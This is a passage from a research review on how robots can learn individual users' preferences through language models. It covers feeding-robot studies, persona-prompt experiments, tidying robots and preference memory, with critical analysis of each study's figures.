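At this setting, the undecided part is never the largest as long as the scores are positive. When a single program scores two attempts almost equally, it assigns about 0.35 to each attempt and only about 0.30 to the undecided part, and adding more programs shrinks the undecided part further. So PrefCLM picks a winner even when both attempts suit the user almost equally well.

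### Did the users get what they asked for?

Wang and colleagues tested PrefCLM with ten people and a real robot arm that brought small balls, standing in for food, to the mouth on a spoon. They started with a policy that had learned in simulation to reach the mouth, then trained it further for each person, using what that person had said they wanted. They showed the person the result about every two hours of training, three times in all, and used the person's comments to revise the scoring programs.

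The study compared the final version of PrefCLM with the starting policy, which had no further training, and with PrefEVO. PrefEVO received the same kinds of wishes and comments, but it used a single language model and searched for one best scoring program. Each person tried each version three times, in random order and without knowing which was which, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Satisfaction was significantly higher with PrefCLM than with either alternative. People also rated the robot as feeling more personalised with PrefCLM than with PrefEVO.

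This is the most direct evidence here that a wish stated in plain words can change how a robot treats the person who stated it. But PrefCLM's policy had hours more training than the starting policy, so it might have been more pleasant for everyone. PrefEVO is a fairer comparison on training time, but it also used the person's words, so the difference between the two systems reflects how each handled those words. A better test would have each participant try two robots, one trained on their own wishes and one trained on someone else's. If people rated the two about equally, the benefit would have come from the extra training rather than personalisation.

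Much of the improvement probably came from the participants' comments, since one participant said the robot felt closer to what they wanted "after each of my comments". The participants were staff and students with an average age of 24.5, and they may have found it easier to describe a spoon's path than many people who depend on a feeding robot would.

PrefCLM relies on the robot's records, which works for preferences about speed or the curve of a path, but not for preferences that depend on something the robot doesn't record, such as whether the user is in the middle of a sentence.

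Words also leave amounts unspecified. "Slowly" could mean 5 centimetres per second or 15, but a program needs a specific number. Until the user comments, that number is a language model's guess at what people usually mean by "slowly", which may not be what this user means.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) handles this by using words only for what matters and demonstrations for how much. Its reward for each moment is a weighted sum,

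reward = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + …

where each φ is something the robot can measure, such as the distance between a cup and a laptop, and each θ is its weight. Suppose the user says, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model adds the distance to the laptop to the list, broadens it to cover other electronics, and removes items that no longer seem relevant, such as the distance to a bowl. The user's demonstrations then set the weights.

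The broadening step matters because a rival method that can only add items scored 1.00 when the correction required a new item, but 0.59 when it required broadening an old one, on a scale from 0 (worst possible behaviour) to 1 (best). But broadening is a guess based on what most people would mean. The guess is safe for laptops and phones, but someone who asks the robot to stay away from one particular chair may have a reason that doesn't extend to the others.

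### Labels from a language model that reads the records

Jian, Wei and colleagues, in *LAPP*, also avoid images, but their language model labels the pairs itself. GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, receives a description of the behaviour the researchers want and the numerical records of two attempts. For a four-legged robot, the records include its speed, height, tilt and which feet are touching the ground. A reward model learns from GPT-4o mini's preference labels, and the robot receives this learned reward in addition to an ordinary reward for doing the task.

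One experiment separates task from style unusually well. The task was to walk at 1.5 metres per second, and the stated preference was for either quick steps or slow ones:

| | Told to step quickly | Told to step slowly |
|---|---|---|
| LAPP | 4.54 steps per second | 1.67 steps per second |
| Eureka, where a language model writes the reward program | 3.06 | 2.38 |
| Ordinary reward, with no stated preference | 2.78 | 2.78 |

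At that speed, LAPP's quick walk covers about 33 centimetres per step and its slow walk about 90. The robot learned these two very different ways of doing the same job because of a sentence in the teacher's prompt. Jian and colleagues also asked for a bounding gait, in which the two front feet land together and then the two back feet. LAPP came closer to it than Eureka did. The researchers then put bounding and trotting policies on a real robot, and both worked.

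The reward model needed some memory to learn this. In the stepping experiment, it received the last eight moments of movement. An otherwise identical version that received only the current moment failed to control either the rhythm or the gait. Teachers that score single images probably face a similar problem, because the reward model can lose a preference about rhythm even when every label is correct.

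LAPP's results show that a language model can judge a robot by more than success when its prompt states a preference. But the researchers made the job easier by choosing by hand which numbers to include, and a list of when each foot touches the ground is nearly all anyone needs to judge stepping rhythm. They point out that too many numbers may confuse the model and too few may leave out what it needs. With a household robot, nobody would know in advance whether the user will care about rhythm, noise or how the robot moves around a pet. The researchers also supplied the preferences themselves, so nobody has checked whether an ordinary user would have been satisfied with the result.

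### Putting the preference in the robot's own prompt

A simpler plan is to leave out the teacher and tell the robot what the user wants. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Li and colleagues tested six of them on LIBERO-PeRM, with prompts that stated the task and then the preference. These experiments test the robot's policy, not a teacher, so they concern the last of the four steps.

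The best policy, π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, completed 97.5% of the tasks with a motion preference but scored only 24.4% on preference satisfaction. For preferences about skills, such as picking up a mug by its handle, it completed every task but scored 25.0% on satisfaction.

Each attempt gets a satisfaction label of 0, ¼, ¾ or 1, and a failed task counts as 0. If every successful attempt had been labeled ¼, the scores would be 0.975 × 25% = 24.4% and 1.00 × 25% = 25.0%, exactly as reported. So the scores don't necessarily mean that the robot followed the preference a quarter of the time. It's quite possible that it moved much as it would have without the preference and received partial credit by accident.

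By contrast, when preferences came from a user profile, such as liking red objects or sweet drinks, π0.5 completed only 19.1% of the tasks, and satisfaction was also 19.1%. With these preferences, moving the wrong object usually means failing the task as well.

Li and colleagues then trained π0.5 on demonstrations that followed the stated preferences:

| Type of preference | Tasks completed before training | Satisfaction before | Tasks completed after training | Satisfaction after |
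|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 97.5% | 24.4% | 90.0% | 85.4% |
| Skill | 100.0% | 25.0% | 78.9% | 76.7% |
| User profile | 19.1% | 19.1% | 86.7% | 85.2% |

After training, the robot usually satisfied the preference when it completed the task. But it failed more of the tasks with motion and skill preferences, which is a drawback for a user who mainly wants the mug on the table.

The robot had more trouble when the preference was only implied. For example, some prompts said that guests would use the items immediately instead of "speed up", or that the mug had just come out of the microwave instead of asking the robot to use the handle. Preference satisfaction fell to 42.6%. Adding ordinary demonstrations without preferences to the training raised it to 70.1%, but lowered satisfaction of motion preferences in the standard prompts from 85.4% to 66.1%, mainly because the robot failed more of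 those tasks.

Training also carried over poorly to new surroundings. When the task and preference stayed the same but the scene's layout changed, task completion across all preference types fell from 85.0% to 37.5%, and satisfaction fell from 82.5% to 28.4%. The robot did even worse when the task was also new. A robot that learns to follow someone's preferences in one kitchen may therefore need more training if the kitchen is rearranged.

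The robot also had trouble combining preferences and separating them. The researchers trained it on two preferences separately and then gave it both at once. It completed the task and satisfied both preferences in 25% of tests outside the training conditions. In another experiment, they trained it on one preference alone and on that preference together with a second, then asked for only the second. It completed 37.5% of the tasks and never satisfied that second preference. This is a serious limitation because users often have several preferences and drop some of them from day to day, as the FEAST user did when he ate alone.

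### What a policy's failure implies about its teacher

The 24.4% is a score for policies, not for vision-language teachers. A policy has to turn "slow down" into motor commands, while a teacher only has to recognise the slower of two attempts. A VLM might therefore judge a stated preference well even if a policy built on a similar model can't carry it out.

If anything, the result strengthens the case for having a teacher. The untrained policies mostly did not follow preferences stated in their prompts, and π0.5 learned to do so after training on suitable examples. Planning programs produced those examples and built the preference into the movement, so the examples were cleaner than a VLM's labels would be. LAPP shows that a robot can also learn a style from a language model's labels, at least when the style is obvious from the records. The language model costs about $3 per training run,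 so repeating the training for a new home would be affordable, though a household robot would also need somewhere safe to practise.

LIBERO-PeRM contains most of what is needed to test teachers directly. It has demonstrations of the same task in the same layout, with and without the preference, and programs have already measured how well each one satisfies it. Researchers could give a VLM such a pair and the stated preference, and ask which attempt follows the preference better. They could repeat the question with each attempt shown as a final frame, a drawn path, a video and movement records. If the VLM chose correctly from the records but not from the video, the problem would be how it interprets what it sees. If it failed with both, even when the prompt explained how to measure the preference, the problem would more likely be how it weighs the user's wish against the task.

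## Can a description of the person stand in for the person?

Few people would think to tell a robot's developers how high its arm should rest between bites. They or a relative can more easily describe who they are: "Ruth is 78, lives alone, values her independence and hates fuss." A vision-language teacher given this persona prompt first has to guess what Ruth wants from a description that doesn't mention arms or plates. It then has to judge the robot's movements, as it does when the user states a wish.

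Persona prompts may help because traits carry some information about preferences. Takayama and Pantofaru, for example, found that agreeable people came closer to a robot. A teacher given a user's traits can choose what similar people prefer instead of what most people prefer, so it can beat the user-blind limit. But people with the same traits often want different things, and a model may exaggerate what a trait implies, or ignore the description and give the answer most people would.

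### How much a trait has to explain

Suppose that 60% of users want a slow robot, 40% want a fast one, and half of all users are cautious. Let the share who want it slow be 0.6 + δ among cautious users and 0.6 − δ among the rest. The trait then explains this share of the variation in what people want:

δ² / (0.6 × 0.4)

If the trait explains 10% of the variation, δ is 0.155, so 75.5% of cautious users and 44.5% of the others want the robot slow. A teacher that chooses slow for cautious users and fast for the others is right for 65.5% of users, compared with 60% for a teacher that isn't given the trait.

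If the trait explains only 3% of the variation, 68.5% of one group and 51.5% of the other want the robot slow. Those are majorities in both groups, so the teacher should choose slow for everyone, and knowing the trait doesn't help. With a 60–40 split, a trait has to explain more than about 4% of the variation before it changes any of the teacher's choices.

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, analysed ten datasets in which people rated texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness or irony. The raters' demographic details, and in some datasets their attitudes and habits, explained at most 10.6% of the total variation in ratings. Much of that variation comes from differences between the texts. Judging from their figures, these details explain between about 1% and 15% of the variation among people rating the same text. By contrast, such details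 explained 72% of the variation in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election.

Preferences about robots are probably more like the ratings than the votes. In *Understanding Engagement and Intrusiveness in Assistive Human-Robot Interaction Using Individual Traits* (2026), gender was the only significant predictor of which of two assistive systems people preferred, and personality generally had subtle effects.

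### Early tests of persona prompts

Hu and Collier also tested whether language models predict a person's ratings better when the prompt describes that person. Across six models and four datasets, the improvements were modest. GPT-4 did better on irony but slightly worse on the other three datasets. On survey questions, the prompts helped more when personal details were more closely related to people's answers. The best models captured up to 81% of the variation that a statistical model trained on real answers could explain. So those models could use a description when it contained relevant information, but most descriptions contained little.

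Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, tested a task closer to a robot teacher's. A model read a description of a real person and chose which of two responses that person would prefer or give. GPT-4 was right 72.5% of the time on average, but the average covers very different tasks:

| Task | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Matching Reddit posts to their writers | 94.6% |
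| Choosing between chatbot replies | 72.8% |
| Answering opinion surveys | 63.5% |
| Predicting reactions to upsetting news | 59.1% |

Dong and colleagues doubt that the Reddit task tests personalisation at all, because the description can nearly give away the answer. If the person is described as enjoying outdoor activities, it's easy to choose "I love hiking" over a wish to watch films indoors.

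On chatbot replies, GPT-4 was right 72.7% of the time whether it had the full description or only the least important detail from it, so it was probably choosing the reply that most people would like. On the surveys, the full description raised accuracy, but only from 58.8% to 63.4%.

Some of the difficulty is that the descriptions contain too little information. Knowing that someone is a doctor, for instance, doesn't tell you much about what they like to drink. When human judges received the same descriptions for 300 survey questions, their majority answers were right 63.3% of the time, about the same as GPT-4's 62.3%.

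When Dong and colleagues had GPT-4 rate its certainty from 1 to 100, the ratings gave some indication of when a description was uninformative. On the surveys, GPT-4 was right in 80.4% of the cases it rated as highly certain and in 60.2% of the others. A robot's teacher could therefore label only the pairs it rates as highly certain. But GPT-4 gave that rating in only 16% of the survey cases, so most pairs would go unlabelled.

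### Longer descriptions

If short descriptions say too little, an obvious remedy is to write longer ones. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, about 128,000 characters in all. The model then predicted the person's answers in 19 new studies. An accuracy of 1 means perfect predictions, and the correlation measures how well the model distinguished one person from another:

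| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Random answers had an accuracy of 0.629, so most of the improvement over chance came from predicting how people in general answer. The long description only slightly helped the model tell people apart.

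Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, examined what the models were missing. They divided each answer into four parts:

answer = average answer to the question + the person's general tendency + the person's stable view on this question + noise

Researchers separated the stable parts of people's answers from the noise using a survey that had put the same questions to the same people twice, typically about four weeks apart. Of the variation around the average answer, 38.8% was noise, 6.4% came from people's general tendencies, and 54.8% came from their stable views on particular questions. A language model given a description of the person recovered about a third of the general tendencies but only a tenth of the particular views. The person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of those views.

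A general tendency might be that a person wants a robot to do everything more slowly. A particular view might be that the robot should bring the fork in slowly but load the dishwasher fast. Hertel and colleagues found that people's preferences about motion varied between tasks, so particular views probably matter a lot for robots too. A character sketch conveys the general tendency much better than it conveys particular views.

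Ahn and colleagues also showed that descriptions contain some information about individuals. In the data from Peng and colleagues, predictions from the long descriptions explained 4.44% of the variation around the average answers. When Ahn and colleagues reassigned the predictions to other participants, the figure fell to at most 0.036%. But predicting the average answer for everyone was still more accurate than using the model's personal predictions.

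Better use of the same information could help somewhat. A simple regression using the same records explained 9.00% of the variation, though it also learned from other people's answers to the question. Switching to GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro didn't help, and training GPT-4.1 on people's earlier answers made it worse at recovering their particular views.

More recent studies using other data had similar results. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) gave models people's true scores on the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits. In many set-ups, the models' answers stayed close to the population average or to their own default expectations. Jia (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, found that personas did best on questions where people's answers varied little and worst on subjective questions and rare answers. Those harder cases are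 where a robot's teacher most needs a description.

The source of the description also matters. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a language model read some of a person's ratings and write a short description of the values behind them. In the four largest datasets, these descriptions kept over 70% of the useful information in the ratings. They were more informative than demographic details in every dataset that had both, except a survey of political and social opinions. So a short description can convey a good deal about a person, as long as its writer has seen the person make similar choices.

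### Traits and stated wishes

A user description can state a trait, such as "Ruth values her independence", or a wish, such as "wait until Ruth nods before bringing the fork". Only the wish is specific enough for the teacher to choose between two videos. The trait could mean that Ruth wants to approve every bite, or that she wants the robot to feed her without asking. If the teacher uses the wrong interpretation, its labels will be consistently wrong, and the robot will reliably learn to do something she dislikes.

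Many wishes also have exceptions that can't be guessed from a person's traits. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) gives its simulated users preferences that common sense can't predict, such as black coffee in general but herbal tea when drowsy.

A trait can also affect unrelated judgements. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, changed a simulated user's attitude to risk and found that the language model's choice of phone-case colour often changed as well. When they added a sentence giving the user a definite preference on the unrelated matter, such as a liking for muted colours, the choice changed noticeably in 0% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the model. When the added sentence said that the user had no preference, the choice still changed in 37.7% to 76.3% of cases.

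These were text-only choices, but a robot's teacher could easily make the same mistake. If the prompt says a user is cautious, the teacher may also favour a robot that talks less. Adding "she likes the robot to chat" would probably correct this, but "she doesn't mind how much it talks" might not.

Stated wishes can have side effects too. In one set of tests by Ren and colleagues, stating a preference such as muted colours weakened the intended effect of the main trait by 11.5% on average, and by 23.5% in the worst model. The wishes in a long list could therefore interfere with one another, though much less than traits would.

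### Sixteen personalities and a companion robot

The studies so far concern people's opinions and ratings, not robots. *InterSocialBench* has 210 written scenarios about a companion robot at home. The robot can choose from up to 18 behaviours, such as comforting someone, staying quietly nearby, exploring or going to its charger. One hundred people each judged 40 scenarios. They marked behaviours as appropriate or inappropriate and picked the one they most wanted, giving 3,830 usable first choices.

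In one scenario, the robot's battery is low, and in about 25 minutes it has a job that requires moving around. Eleven of 16 people most wanted it to go and recharge. Only one most wanted it to keep the user quiet company, but 12 of the 17 people who judged that behaviour called it appropriate. A robot that stayed would therefore be wrong if judged by what people most wanted, but mostly fine if judged by what they considered appropriate.

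Seven language models answered every scenario once under each of 16 personality descriptions. The researchers then treated each model's 16 answers as votes and took the most popular behaviour as its choice:

| Method | Matched the person's first choice | Person marked it appropriate | Person marked it inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 10.3% | 48.4% | 37.3% |
| Behaviours people chose most in other scenarios | 15.4% | 40.2% | 44.7% |
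| Vote of GPT-5.6-sol's 16 personas | 41.0% | 81.5% | 11.7% |
| Vote of all seven models' personas | 39.8% | 82.2% | 12.0% |

GPT-5.6-sol's choices were usually acceptable, even when they weren't what someone most wanted. But the vote gives everyone the same answer in each scenario, as a generic teacher would, and its 41.0% is fairly close to the user-blind limit of 49.1%. This is more evidence that models know shared norms, but it doesn't show that a persona helps predict what a particular person wants.

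The separate answers under each persona are more relevant. Giving the models personalities did not make their answers as varied as people's. With the number of responses matched, people averaged 4.68 distinct choices per scenario, and the models averaged between 2.06 and 3.46. GPT-5.6-sol, which had the best vote among the single models reported, averaged 2.52.

Six of the seven models also chose social contact less often than people did. People's first choices involved it 29.4% of the time, compared with 18.7% to 22.9% for those models. A robot that followed any of the six would leave people alone more often than they wanted.

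Part of the gap in variety may come from people's inconsistency. Each person answered one scenario twice, and only 43 of the 99 usable pairs had the same first choice both times. This also limits how well anyone could predict the choices. Suppose that a person picks each behaviour with a fixed probability π₁, π₂ and so on, and answers independently each time. The chance of the same answer twice is then

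π₁² + π₂² + …

and a teacher that knew the person perfectly would be right with a probability equal to the largest π. The largest π can't be more than the square root of that sum. If 43 out of 99 is typical, even perfect knowledge of every person would match at most about 66% of first choices.

This estimate is rough because it rests on one repeated question per person. The researchers warn that a single repeat can't distinguish inattention from a real change of mind. People may also switch between behaviours they like about equally. A randomly chosen behaviour was appropriate almost half the time, so there was often more than one good option.

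InterSocialBench has other limits as a test of persona prompts. Most importantly, the 16 personalities did not describe the 100 respondents, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a true description of a real user helps. It also has no condition in which the models answered repeatedly without a persona, so we can't tell how much of the variety in their answers came from the personalities rather than chance. Finally, the benchmark is text-only, and its questionnaire was in Chinese.

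### Real people's profiles

In *RobotEQ 3.0*, Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026) did use true descriptions. Twenty people completed a 78-item questionnaire about their background, personality, empathy, independence, experience with robots, and trust in them. The researchers kept the ten whose answers differed most and showed each of them pictures of 1,800 scenes. For each scene, participants chose the robot actions they preferred from five written options, picking 2.24 on average.

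Eighteen open-weight VLMs predicted each person's choices, first without a profile and then with one. The score is the average of two measures. The first is whether the model chose at least one action that the person chose. The second is the overlap between the two sets of actions:

overlap = 2 × number of actions chosen by both / (number chosen by the model + number chosen by the person)

Profiles raised every model's score by 2.3 to 16.8 points. This is the most direct evidence that describing the user to a VLM helps, but there are several reasons to doubt that the models learned much about the individuals.

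First, the researchers tried ten versions of the profile for each person and model, nine with a single trait and one with the full profile, and reported the version that scored best on the test answers. Even if all ten were equally useful, the best-scoring one would look better than the others by luck.

The content of the profile also seems to have mattered little in some cases. For the first participant, Qwen3.5-4B scored 58.8 without a profile, between 76.0 and 78.4 with any one of the nine traits, and 75.8 with the full profile. Adding any profile may have changed how the model answered. That is a simpler explanation than that scores for traits as different as openness and neuroticism each reveal almost the same amount about which actions someone prefers, and that the full profile reveals slightly less.

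With a profile, the model may have chosen more actions. A model that always chose all five would get full marks on the first measure. Given how many actions people chose, its overlap would be between about 0.54 and 0.62, so its combined score would be between about 77 and 81. The best model with its best profiles scored 74.8. The score therefore rewards longer answers. In the paper's example, the model predicts one action without the profile and three with it.

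Adding profile information could also lower a model's score. For the third participant, Qwen3-VL-4B scored 46.1 without a profile and between 24.6 and 35.8 when given a single trait. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that no trait was consistently the most useful and that the full profile was not always the best. People with similar levels of trust in robots tended to make similar choices, while those with similar levels of extraversion tended to make less similar ones. With only ten participants, either pattern could be due to chance.

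Zhang and colleagues compare results with and without a participant's profile, but they don't test the model with someone else's profile. Ahn and colleagues' swap would help show whether the gain depends on whose profile the model gets. If the model scored as well with another participant's profile, the gain would have nothing to do with the person.

### The missing test with robot video

RobotEQ 3.0 uses still pictures and written actions, so it can't show whether a profile helps a VLM judge how a robot moves. A search in December 2026 found no study that gives a VLM a real user's own description and checks the VLM's labels of robot videos against that user's labels.

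Existing studies each address part of this question. *R2S-Eval* has a VLM compare robot videos, but by general standards of quality. *StARS* predicts how individual people rate robot actions, but it learns from their past ratings rather than from a description of them. *A Dataset for Dynamic Human Preferences for Vision Language Models* (Gao, Hadfield-Menell and Ma, 2026) tests whether VLMs can follow preferences supplied in the prompt, using an automatically generated benchmark.

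The experiment wouldn't be difficult to run. A few dozen people could describe themselves, state any wishes they have about a robot, and then compare pairs of videos in which the robot completes the same task in different ways. A VLM would label the same pairs with no description, with the person's own description, with another participant's description, and with the person's stated wishes. Repeating some pairs would show how consistent each person's choices are.

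Invented users would be cheaper, but Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* that current ways of generating personas with language models systematically bias simulations. An invented user also has no real preferences to check the labels against.

The most informative pairs would be those where a person disagrees with most other people. Suppose a description of Ruth raises the VLM's accuracy from 70% to 75% over all pairs. If the gain comes from pairs where she agrees with the majority, the description may only have helped the VLM predict what people generally like. If the gain comes from pairs where she is in the minority, and disappears when the VLM receives someone else's description, the VLM is using information specific to Ruth.

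## Can a robot learn a household's habits from a few examples and questions?

Ruth's choice of shelf for her mugs is an arbitrary household convention, so no pretrained model can know it and no description of her character will reveal it. In other ways, conventions are easier to handle than preferences about movement. A kitchen has a limited number of shelves, and with "mugs go on the shelf by the sink" the robot doesn't have to guess an amount, as it does with "slowly". A vision-language teacher could also check the result in one still image, because a mug on the wrong shelf stays there.

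A short text in the prompt could therefore describe a household's convention, much as LIBERO-PeRM's user profiles describe what someone likes. But few people would want to list where everything in their home goes, and they may not know all their own rules, just as people's stated habits didn't fully capture the order in which they ate. So several systems have a language model write the text from examples of what the person does or from their answers to questions.

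### From examples to a rule

Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023), in *TidyBot*, used this approach for a robot that picks things up off the floor and puts them away:

1. The user gives a few examples in words. In one case, the drawer is for white socks and a yellow shirt, and the closet is for two shirts, one black and one dark purple.
2. A language model summarises the examples as a rule, which is that light-coloured clothes go in the drawer and dark-coloured clothes in the closet.
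3. The language model applies the rule to new objects. It assigns black socks and navy socks to the closet, and a white shirt and a beige shirt to the drawer.

When the language model had the same examples but didn't write a rule first, it put the black and navy socks in the drawer and the beige shirt in the closet. It seems to have sorted by type of clothing, which is sensible but isn't how this user stores clothes.

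The researchers tested the method on 96 written scenarios set in living rooms, bedrooms, kitchens and pantries. Each scenario has two to five places to put things, with two example objects and two new objects for each place. A random guess would be right about 30% of the time.

| What the language model used | New objects put in the right place |
|---|---|
| Common sense only | 45.6% |
| The user's examples | 78.5% |
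| A rule it wrote from the examples | 91.2% |
| A rule a person wrote from the examples | 97.5% |

The language model was a version of GPT-3, so a current model would probably do better with the examples alone. But even a much more capable model wouldn't improve much on the 45.6%, because it would still lack the information it needs. Common sense still beats guessing because tidying isn't wholly arbitrary. In *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2025) describe four reasons for putting an object somewhere: it fits the space, it is easy to reach, it is near related things, or people would expect to find it there. A pretrained model has some information about the last two, but the first two depend on the home and on what its residents use most.

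The benchmark is easier than a real home would be, because the researchers invented the preferences and nearly all of them follow a clear principle such as category, material or function. In a separate study, 40 people compared TidyBot's placements with those of the best rival method. They preferred TidyBot's 46.9% of the time and the rival's 19.1% of the time, and otherwise had no preference. They were asked which placements better fitted the examples on the screen, so the study didn't measure which they would want at home.

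On a real robot, the system put 85.0% of 240 objects in the right place. The overhead camera located 92.5% of the objects, the image classifier identified the right category for 95.5% of those, and the arm succeeded in 96.2% of its movements. These three figures multiply to 85.0%, so the failures came from seeing and handling objects, not from the rules. The rules also made classification more accurate, because the classifier only had to choose between the few categories in a rule, such as light and dark clothes. When it had to choose between the names of all the objects in the scenario, its accuracy fell to 70.7%.

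Wu and colleagues also used written rules for one choice of style, whether to place an object or toss it. From four examples, the language model wrote that the robot should place shirts and toss socks. So a short rule can specify a style when the options are distinct, named actions, though it wouldn't specify how hard to throw.

The language model's most common mistake was to list the example objects instead of writing a general rule, which doesn't help with new objects. It also sometimes merged two places, such as the top and bottom drawers, into "drawers". A user could spot either mistake by reading the rule.

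### Learning an arrangement without a rule

Kapelyukh and Johns (2021), in *My House, My Rules*, did without a written rule. Their neural network, NeatNet, represents a person's tidying preferences as a short list of numbers called a preference vector. One part of the network converts a scene that the person has arranged into a vector. Another part takes the vector and a set of objects, and predicts where that person would put each object. Training minimises

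squared error in the predicted positions + β × D

where D measures how far the network's estimate of the vector strays from a standard bell curve, and β sets how much this counts. Because the vector is short, the network has to use it for facts that affect many objects at once, such as which hand the person uses.

Seventy-five people arranged scenes in a simulator. The researchers trained NeatNet on 67 of them and tested it on the other eight. In one test, they hid an object on each person's dining table, and NeatNet predicted its position from the rest of the table. The table below compares its average error with that of a method that always used the object's average position across the training users:

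| Hidden object | Error using the average position | NeatNet's error |
|---|---|---|
| Cup | 11.4 cm | 5.7 cm |
| Fork | 15.1 cm | 1.2 cm |
| Knife | 13.5 cm | 1.4 cm |
| Plate | 1.6 cm | 2.0 cm |

People put the plate in almost the same place, so the average was already a good prediction and personal information didn't help. Left-handed and right-handed people formed separate clusters when the researchers plotted their vectors, so the fork's position probably depends on handedness, and a fork placed halfway between the two groups' positions would suit neither group.

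The eight test users also rated whole arrangements from 0 to 10. For the dining table and an office desk, NeatNet averaged 9.0, while a method that had learned only general tidying preferences averaged 7.4. On the dining table, users rated NeatNet's version of their arrangement slightly above their own, probably because it corrected small misalignments.

A written rule could hardly specify a fork's position to within about a centimetre. However, NeatNet uses the arrangements of people with similar tastes to predict what a new user wants, so it may fail on a convention that none of those people shared. It is also harder to correct. Anyone can change "drawer" to "closet" in a written rule, but a user can't tell which number in a vector makes the robot misplace the mugs.

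### Choosing what to try next

What a robot learns from examples depends on which ones the user gives. TidyBot's four examples also fit the rule that dark shirts go in the closet and everything else goes in the drawer, which would put black socks in the drawer. The robot could resolve this by asking one question about black socks.

Silver, Jenamani and colleagues (2025), in *Coloring Between the Lines*, built a system that chooses its own tests. Engineers first write fixed constraints that every plan must satisfy, such as reaching the plate without the arm hitting anything. This usually leaves many plans, since a feeding robot, for example, could safely put the plate in various positions and offer ketchup, barbecue sauce or no sauce. Personal constraints then narrow the choice. Some contain a number, such as how much of the user's view the arm may block, and others contain a text summary,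 such as which sauces the user likes with which foods. A language model, GPT-4o mini, rewrites the summary as the user answers questions, then uses it to judge whether the user would like an option.

The fixed constraints limit the harm from a wrong guess about the user. A bad summary may lead the robot to choose the wrong sauce, but it won't lead to a collision if the engineers wrote the constraints correctly.

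To decide what to try next, the system estimates the probability p that the user would accept an option and computes its entropy,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 0 when the system is certain of the answer and reaches its maximum of 1 when p is 0.5. While exploring, the robot chooses the plan with the highest average entropy across its personal constraints, but only from plans that satisfy all the fixed ones.

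In one example, a robot fetches books for a user who has enjoyed *1984*. It brings *The Double Helix* because it can't predict whether the user likes nonfiction, so the entropy of its prediction is near 1. It is more certain that the user would like *Fahrenheit 451*, another dystopian novel. If it gives that a probability of 0.9, the entropy is only 0.47. The user dislikes *The Double Helix*, and the robot infers that *Cosmos*, also nonfiction, would be a bad choice too.

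This only works if the probabilities reflect real doubt, and GPT-4o mini was often almost certain of wrong answers. Silver and colleagues therefore had it rate each option from 0 to 10, and calculated

p = (0 × p₀ + 1 × p₁ + … + 10 × p₁₀) / 10

where p₀ to p₁₀ are the probabilities it gave to the eleven ratings. They also had it write several possible summaries of the user's taste, so that one early answer wouldn't rule out the alternatives.

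When the robot explores, the user sometimes gets a book they dislike. Entropy is also high both when the robot hasn't yet learned a preference and when the preference really varies. If someone wants ketchup half the time for no particular reason, p should stay near 0.5, and the robot will keep testing whether they want it. Even so, the method learned faster than four alternatives in three simulated settings. One alternative always acted on what it had learned so far, and in the book setting it never got far beyond the first book that the user liked.

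Silver and colleagues then tested the system online with 60 people. Each person saw five imaginary meals, some eaten alone and others with a friend or in front of the television. For each meal, the system chose the plate's position, the arm's position, the sauce, the signal for the next bite, and whether the robot should speak. A baseline, which resembles what this report calls a generic teacher, made the same choices using the same language model but no personal data. It could infer that peanut butter would be odd with chips, but not whether a particular person prefers ketchup or barbecue sauce.

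Participants compared the two sets of choices without knowing which was which, then reported what they would have wanted. The system learned from those answers before the next meal. People significantly preferred its choices to the baseline's at every meal after the first, and it predicted their answers more accurately as the meals went on. Participants' choices also varied a lot, with 29 different sequences of sauce choices among the 60 participants.

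This is good evidence that a few answers can add information that common sense can't supply. It is weaker evidence that the written summaries help, because the study had no baseline that repeated the person's previous answers. Ketchup and barbecue sauce were the options at three of the five meals, so repeating the last choice might have worked well. The second meal is a better test because its sauces were new, and people already preferred the personalised choices there. But their earlier answers about speech and the signal for the next bite could still have applied.

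One person also completed the first four meals online and then ate the fifth with a real feeding arm. The robot moved the plate so its arm would not block the person's view. When the researchers added a drink, the robot applied the same rule to drinking without asking more questions. This saves the user effort as long as the preference is the same for both tasks.

A personal constraint can also be impossible to satisfy. In a simulated kitchen that often lacked enough of an ingredient to suit the user, a robot that served only meals matching the user's preferences served a meal just 31% of the time. A version that could drop the preferences when necessary always served a meal, but only 21% of its meals matched them. Silver and colleagues suggest telling the user about the problem and offering a meal chosen without regard to their preferences.

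### Rules that go out of date

People's preferences and kitchen layouts change over time. Liang and colleagues tested what happens to a robot's memory when preferences change, using simulated users that include the one who drinks herbal tea only when drowsy. The robot keeps short notes about each user. If the notes don't cover a request, it can ask one question before acting. If it makes a mistake, the user corrects it and it revises the notes.

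The household tests used 40 simulated users with 30 tasks each. After the robot had learned their preferences, the researchers tested it on new tasks without any feedback. They then reversed the users' preferences, let the robot learn again, and tested it once more:

| Robot | Tasks right before the change | Tasks right after the change |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% |
| Memory, questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% |
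| Memory, corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% |
| Memory, questions and corrections | 70.5% | 68.8% |

After the change, the robot that only asked questions did worse than the robot with no memory. It already had a note for each request, so it saw nothing to ask about and kept following the old preference. (The robot with no memory did better after the change, perhaps because the new preferences were closer to common sense, such as an energy drink for someone drowsy.)

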